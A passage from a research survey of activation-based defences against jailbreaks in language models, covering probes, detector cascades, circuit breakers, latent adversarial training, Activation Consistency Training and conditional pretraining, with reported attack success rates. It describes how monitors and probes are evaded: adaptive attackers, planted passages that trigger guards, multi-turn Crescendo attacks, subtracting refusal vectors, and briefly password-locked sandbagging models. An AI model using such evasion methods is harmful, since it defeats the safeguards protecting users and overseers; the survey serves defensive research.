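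The four detectors' true positive rates, the shares of attacks they caught, fell towards zero. HiddenDetect compares the activation at the last token with a refusal direction. It missed 78% of attacks on Llama 2 and 90% of those on Vicuna, another small open model, in the sense that these attacks escaped detection and also drew a harmful answer. SaP, another of the four, also did badly in Tran and colleagues' adaptive test. Prompts that only sounded harmful raised the number of false alarms.

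MTK, the detector proposed in reply, follows a prompt through the layers. At each layer, it finds the prompt's nearest neighbours in a fixed collection of harmless prompts and records their ranks. Harmless prompts tend to stay among harmless neighbours throughout, while jailbreaks tend to start near harmful requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers. MTK learns the usual pattern from harmless prompts alone and flags departures from it.

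On Llama 2, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sound alarming. It caught 85% under an adaptive attack on Vicuna. This is a large improvement, but the test comes from MTK's own designers. MTK also relies on ranks of neighbours, which change in jumps and so give a gradient search little information. Some of its resistance may therefore come from the difficulty of the search, as may also be true of AlphaSteer. MTK's 5% false alarm rate is also a hundred times the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flags.

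An attacker can mislead a probe without using gradients. Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, had language models write conversations intended to do this. The probe was trained to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which much could go wrong or be gained, rather than harmful requests. After each batch, the attacking model received feedback on which attempts had worked and why. A second model judged which conversations were actually high-stakes.

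The probe, on Llama-3.3-70B, had an AUROC of 0.91 on data unlike its training set. When GPT-5 tried to get high-stakes conversations past the probe undetected, it succeeded in 8.0% of its first attempts and 63.6% of its attempts in the second half of the run. Its success rate at causing false alarms rose from 20.0% to 88.0%. These are shares of the attacker's attempts, so they don't measure how often the probe errs on ordinary traffic. Weaker attackers did much worse, and GPT-OSS-120B's success rate never got far above 7% in either task.

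The probe's score evidently depended heavily on tone and vocabulary. It missed hospital instructions written in a bland administrative tone and flagged exercises explicitly labelled as fictional. In a related test on Qwen3-8B, the probe flagged a question about buying digital brushes for 99 cents because the question came with a paragraph of licence terms.

Blandfort and Graham also report that the probe's failures under attack depend heavily on the threshold. They fixed it at 0.5 because the training data had equal numbers of both classes. A different threshold might reduce one of the two error rates, but not both. The results also call for caution because the attacker could write the assistant's replies, which a real user can't do, and because the judge sometimes gave labels that Blandfort and Graham disagreed with.

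### Setting off a guard on purpose

Text planted in a shared document can trigger a guard, just as it can trigger steering. The guard then blocks every request to summarise the document, and the people affected may never learn why.

A pooling rule that resists padding makes this easier. Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens, of which 990 score −4 each and a planted passage of ten score 8 each. The average is −3.88, close to the clean document's −4, but the highest ten-token window averages 8.

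A second stage limits the damage. In Anthropic's system, text that fools only the probe sends the exchange to a second classifier, which can outweigh the probe. If attackers set off the probe on all traffic, the operator would have to run the second classifier on about 18 times as much traffic. The two-threshold cascade for Gemini is more exposed because it treats any score above the upper threshold as harmful without a second check.

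Researchers have mostly tested parts of this attack rather than the whole. Blandfort and Graham's attackers wrote entire conversations. Bosco and Srinivasan wrapped harmless prompts in jailbreak templates, and some detectors flagged all of them. Neither test planted a passage in someone else's document, so how much text such an attack would need is unknown.

### When a second detector helps

Two detectors that must both be fooled miss a share of attacks equal to

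P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if the same attacks fool both. In the second case, the additional detector raises more false alarms without catching any more attacks.

Anthropic's probe and text classifier seem to make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues compared how detectors ranked the recorded attacks and found that the probe agreed less with the text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other. Averaging the probe with the small text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, while pairing two text classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers tuned the averaging weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, though equal weights did almost as well.

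Those attacks were static. An adaptive attacker searches for an attack that fools both detectors, so even a small overlap in the attacks they miss may be enough. This overlap is likely to be largest when detectors use the same activations. For example, both detectors that the persona wrapper evaded on RWKV-6 used the same altered activations. A text classifier is a different obstacle, and an answer disguised well enough to pass it may no longer be useful.

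How a system combines its detectors affects both its false alarm rate and which detectors an attacker has to fool. If it blocks a response when either of two detectors triggers, the attacker has to fool both, but their false alarms can add up, so two detectors with false alarm rates of 0.1% each can reach 0.2% together. In a cascade, the second detector checks only what the first flags, so fooling the first is enough. In a weighted average, a strongly negative score from one detector can cancel the other's alarm. With Anthropic's weights, for example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −4 average to −0.7.

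Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that monitoring activations is becoming more urgent because capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are already built on the interpretability team's tools for translating activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are mainly meant to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, so this assessment does not directly cover probes for harmful requests. Anthropic's probe is not used alone either, but alongside a classifier that uses the text.

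### What a block tells the attacker

An attacker who sees a block learns that the last attempt triggered the guard. A capable attacker can gain a lot from feedback, as GPT-5 did when it improved from 8.0% to 63.6%, but in that test it also received reasons, which a block doesn't give.

One alternative is to let the response through and flag the conversation for review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after responding. The assessment is a short written verdict rather than a probe's score, but it takes similarly little compute because it reuses the computation already stored for the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

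The same method was much less effective as a real-time block, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It lowered attack success only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see what had triggered it and vary their wording. Anthropic instead runs it in the background and passes accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety staff. This can expose a campaign of misuse, but the review happens too late to stop any single harmful answer.

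## Defences trained into the model

Some defences change the model's weights so that it responds differently to harmful requests. They have no separate detector, threshold or steering strength for an attacker to manipulate. But the model still has to treat harmful and harmless requests differently, and an attacker may be able to manipulate how it tells them apart.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model so that its processing breaks down when it begins to produce harmful content. They use one set of harmful texts and one of ordinary conversations, and the training loss has a part for each:

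L_harmful = max(0, cos(h_original, h_trained))

L_ordinary = ‖h_original − h_trained‖

Both parts of the loss compare the activations of the original model and the trained one on the same text. The first part falls as the angle between the two models' activations widens, and reaches zero at a right angle. The second keeps the trained model's activations on ordinary text close to the original's. Training starts with all the weight on the first part and ends with equal weight on both.

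A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely produces the activations behind a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues elicit these activations by removing the request from some training examples and keeping only the harmful answer.

"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" argues that the representation behind a harmful output does not depend on the attack that elicited it, so a defence that targets this representation need not anticipate particular attacks. The results seemed to support this. Across nine attacks and plain requests, average attack success fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1%, though Llama's refusals of ordinary WildChat requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

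Zou and colleagues also trained probes on the same data and blocked any answer in which a single token triggered the probe. They set the probes' thresholds to match the circuit breakers' refusal rate on WildChat. Average attack success over plain requests and four attacks was:

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
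| Small neural network as probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Removing the separate detector outperformed the better probe by only 3 to 4 points. But the attacks did not target the probes, so an attacker who knew about them might have widened the gap.

Circuit breakers did much worse in later tests. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated an attack that changes the model's input vectors directly instead of choosing words. In the original test, the attack succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama. A better search raised these rates to 57.2% and 51.7%, and checking 20 answers per request instead of one raised both to 100%. The results show that the original search was weak. The attack requires access to the model's input vectors, so it mainly concerns open-weight models, and the results do not show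 that someone typing prompts could do the same.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, broke the defence with text alone. They used Crescendo, a jailbreak that works towards its goal through a series of harmless-looking questions. An attacking model made 20 attempts at each of ten goals, and 54.2% succeeded against Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, only slightly fewer than without them. The exact rate is uncertain because the automatic judge's verdicts did not always match the researchers' own, but the researchers confirmed five successful conversations by hand. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

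### Training against disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training prepares a model for activations that an attack has already shifted. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternate between two steps:

1. Find a disturbance δ, no longer than a limit ε, that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible.
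2. Adjust the weights so that the model still refuses with δ in place.

They add the disturbance to the residual stream at the prompt's tokens, in four layers spread through the model. To keep the model useful, they also train it on ordinary conversations or penalise changes in its predictions on them.

Searching over activations is far cheaper than searching over text. Sheshadri and colleagues' training took about 9 times as much computation as plain refusal training, while an older method that trains against optimised suffixes took 6,558 times as much. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B:

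| Test | Original | Refusal training | With disturbed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts rewritten by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Harmful answer already begun | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG suffixes | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The first three rows are attack success rates. The model in the last column was also trained against disturbed input vectors, so disturbing the inner layers may not account for the whole gain. That model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones. Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that got past the defence. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness.

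The limit ε is a weak point in principle, because training covers only disturbances up to that length and a prompt may move the activations further.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, disturb the model with random vectors instead of searching for the worst disturbance. They first add these vectors at each layer to find the layers where the model most easily stops refusing. Their method, Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training, then adds random vectors at those layers while training the model for 20 steps to give its original answer. Afterwards they average the new weights with the old ones, choosing the proportions so that accuracy on a common-sense test stays within 5 points of the original.

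The training reduced the success rate of random disturbances at and around the most fragile layer by 7 to 35 percentage points across six models. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate fell from 29% to 9%, while GSM8K accuracy fell from 91% to 87%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved least, from 35% to 28%, and its GSM8K accuracy fell by 3 points. The most fragile layer also changed in every model, so the training partly moved the weakness to a different layer.

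Gu and colleagues call the disturbances minor, but they scale each one to the mean and standard deviation of the activation it changes, which makes it exactly as long as that activation. The main test also uses the same kind of random disturbance as the training. Before training, a random disturbance succeeded on 41% of requests at Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's most fragile layer, while one computed from gradients succeeded on 82%, so resistance to random disturbances is weak evidence of resistance to a deliberate attack.

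He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, reduce the cost of latent adversarial training in two ways. They search for disturbances on a smaller copy of the model, without a quarter of its MLP neurons. And they leave the model's weights alone and train only a small correction to its activations:

s(h) = Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

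The rows of R are a few directions in activation space. The correction replaces the activation's components along those directions with values computed from the activation itself. It is therefore a form of input-conditioned steering that is trained against attacks instead of using a separate gate.

The correction must keep a text classifier's decisions right under attack. The researchers tested it only on classifiers, for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, not on models that write answers. The lower-compute version of latent adversarial training cut computation per training step by 29.6% on average, but by only 16% on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B. On that model, optimised suffixes succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 2% with full latent adversarial training and 15% with the lower-compute version. On Qwen2.5-3B, random suffixes succeeded 38% of the time against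 the lower-compute version and 6% against the full one.

### Activation Consistency Training

Consistency training uses the model's response to a plain request as the target for the same request in disguise.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced a version that works on activations, called Activation Consistency Training (ACT). They first experimented on Gemma 2 2B with questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. As the model read such a question, they overwrote its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model then resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer gave only 65%. ACT trains the weights to produce this effect without the overwriting.

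Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, applied ACT to five models that reason in writing before they answer. The loss is

L = Σ ‖h_trained(disguised) − h_original(plain)‖²

with the sum running over every layer and over the tokens that end both prompts. A request and its disguised version usually share no final words, so these are typically about six tokens of the chat template. They close the user's turn, open the model's and begin its reasoning. A second term keeps the activations on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

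The defence does not need a refusal vector or a written refusal as a target. But it can only copy the original model's behaviour, so it does not help with harmful requests that the model answers when asked plainly. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that consistency training can worsen misalignment a model already has.

Shah and colleagues compared ACT with BCT, an older method that trains on outputs. BCT teaches the model to respond to a disguised request with the same reasoning and answer it gave to the plain one. Both methods used the same 100 pairs of harmful requests for each model, plus 100 harmless prompts.

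For the adaptive test, they trained a separate attacker by reinforcement learning against each model and defence. The attacker, a 7-billion-parameter language model, practised on 15 harmful goals. It then made up to 40 attempts at each goal, revising its prompts after seeing the replies and their scores. A goal counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. In the table, "none" means the undefended model:

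| Model | Static: none | Static: ACT | Static: BCT | Adaptive: none | Adaptive: ACT | Adaptive: BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 97% | 0% | 15% |

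BCT did slightly better than ACT on static jailbreaks for two models, but it never beat ACT against the trained attackers. Irpan and colleagues had found that BCT worked better than ACT against jailbreaks, on models that did not reason before answering.

The attackers succeeded on most goals against the undefended models, as a convincing test requires, but they were not the strongest possible. On GPT-OSS-20B, the trained attacker did worse against ACT than the static jailbreaks did. Shah and colleagues did not test attacks that use the defended model's gradients.

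ACT also reduced MMLU accuracy by 3 to 8 points, compared with at most 2.4 for BCT. The largest drop was on GPT-OSS-20B, from 83.1% to 75.2%. The tests of usefulness did not include harmless requests that sound harmful, so the trained models' over-refusal is unknown.

The results were weaker for prompt injection, the kind of hidden instruction that CounterSteer targets. Here the plain prompt contains clean data and the disguised one contains the same data with an instruction added. A smaller trained attacker had eight attempts per example to make the model begin its answer with a particular word:

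| Model | Static: ACT | Adaptive: none | Adaptive: ACT | Adaptive: BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 100.0% | 37.0% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 96.3% | 59.3% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 100.0% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0% | 100.0% | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 90.9% | 49.5% | 42.6% |

(A second table in the paper gives 100% for both defences on Gemma.) Part of the gap between the static and adaptive results comes from the eight attempts, since independent attempts that each succeeded 11% of the time would be enough to produce Qwen3-8B's 59.3%. But 11% is far above 0.7%, and on Gemma the defence stopped almost nothing. Static tests can therefore overstate the strength of a defence without a gate as much as that of one with a gate.

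### What ACT changes inside the model

ACT acts on the tokens just before the model starts to reason, so the decision to refuse may already be in place when reasoning begins. Shah and colleagues tested this by replacing the defended model's reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that argued for compliance. ACT models still refused at least 98% of these jailbreaks, while BCT models complied with most of them. When they also added the first sentence of a harmful answer on Qwen3-8B, the ACT model refused all 82 prompts.

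They then measured the average difference between the activations of the ACT model and those of the original at the shared tokens. This gave a direction d for each layer. If d carries the defence, adding it to the original model should cause refusals, and subtracting it from the ACT model should remove them. The table gives refusal rates:

| Model | Strength | Original plus d, jailbreaks | ACT minus d, jailbreaks | Original plus d, harmless |
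|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 61.2% | 58.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 100.0% | 1.2% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 56.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 10 | 72.4% | 5.1% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 10 | 33.7% | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 400 | 53.2% | Unusable | Unusable |

The effect held both ways on the two Qwen models, though d also made the smaller one refuse many harmless prompts. The other three replications were partial. Phi-4 often returned nothing under steering, so its figures are uncertain, and subtracting d from Gemma's ACT model had no clear effect. Shah and colleagues suspect that each model needs its own layers and steering strength, but the defence may also be more complex in those models.

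At least on Qwen3-8B, much of what ACT adds resembles a refusal vector. An attacker who can edit activations can subtract that vector, just as Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal that ordinary training had produced. An attacker limited to text would have to find a prompt that prevents or cancels the shift.

### Conditional pretraining

All the defences above modify a model that has already learned to write. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, build the control in during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. An ordinary model has to infer from the preceding text what kind of text should come next:

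p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

Here f stands for the kind of text, such as an encyclopaedia entry or a forum post. Whoever writes the context controls the last factor and can use it to make the model produce a different kind of text. If the model receives f as a separate input, the prediction no longer includes that factor.

Castillo and colleagues' main model, Mancelle-3B, has such an input. They divided its training text into segments and labelled each with features from a list of 844. A separate encoder network processes the labels for the coming segment, and the main network can read the encoder's output but not write to it. The labels contain information about the coming segment that the earlier text does not, so they improve the model's predictions and it learns to depend on them. The researchers also spliced documents together to make the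 earlier text less informative.

After training, the model predicts the features of its next segment as it generates text. An operator steers it by blending these predictions with the features they want.

Castillo and colleagues steered models towards 50 concepts and let attackers add a suffix meant to remove the concept while keeping the reply fluent. When another language model wrote and revised the suffixes, Mancelle-3B kept 88% to 92% of its original concept score. Qwen2.5-3B, steered by an instruction in its prompt, kept 26%. When attackers could choose the suffix's input vectors freely, Mancelle-3B kept 81%.

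Added steering vectors had little effect even before the attack, so comparing them with input vectors requires absolute scores rather than the drop in score. After the attack on input vectors, Mancelle-3B scored 1.06 or 0.97 out of 2, depending on how the operator chose the features, and no other method scored above 0.60. The cleanest evidence comes from two smaller models of nearly equal size, trained on the same data. The one with the separate input scored 1.25 to 1.50 after attacks on the input, compared with at most 0.83 for the best method on the ordinary model.

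This advantage does not extend to attackers who can alter activations directly. Adding an opposing vector to the residual stream weakened Mancelle's control about as much as it weakened ordinary steering, probably because the separation protects only the encoder. The encoder's output must still enter the main network's residual stream to influence the text, and an added vector can counteract it there.

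None of these tests involved refusing harmful requests. An operator may want a topic or style in every reply, but wants refusals only for harmful requests, so the system would also need a way to determine when to send the refusal features. A separate detector would reintroduce the gate, and the model's own predictions are based on text that the attacker writes. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate those predictions, though they expect this to require full access to the model.

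The method also requires labelled text, and labelling enough to avoid repeating it during training would take about half as much computation as pretraining. Mancelle-3B, which repeated its data, scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for a similar ordinary model.

### How the model represents the request

A trained defence is harder to switch off with a single edit. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested this on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden performance in ordinary password-locked models, but none after circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains the weights to reroute activations, so the layers after the edit reroute them again. The paper limits this finding to the fixed edits it tested, and notes that attacks fitted to each input defeat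 circuit breaking.

Changing the input can change what the model represents. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell harmful answers from harmless ones using the activations of the circuit-breaker model that Crescendo had defeated. It was 99.9% accurate on single-turn examples. They then gave the model a harmful answer from a successful attack, preceded by varying amounts of the conversation that had led to it. The classifier generally labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful when the model saw more of the conversation, even though the answer's wording stayed the same. With the whole conversation included, the activations were closer to those of harmless answers.

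This contradicts the argument that a harmful output has the same representation whatever attack produced it. Circuit breakers have no external switch for an attacker to turn off, but they act only when the model's activations resemble the harmful ones from training. ACT likewise depends on the model recognising a request it would refuse when that request appears in a new disguise. Bosco and Srinivasan moved a threshold on Falcon-Mamba, but an operator relying on these trained-in defences cannot simply do that, and may have to retrain the model if an attack gets through.
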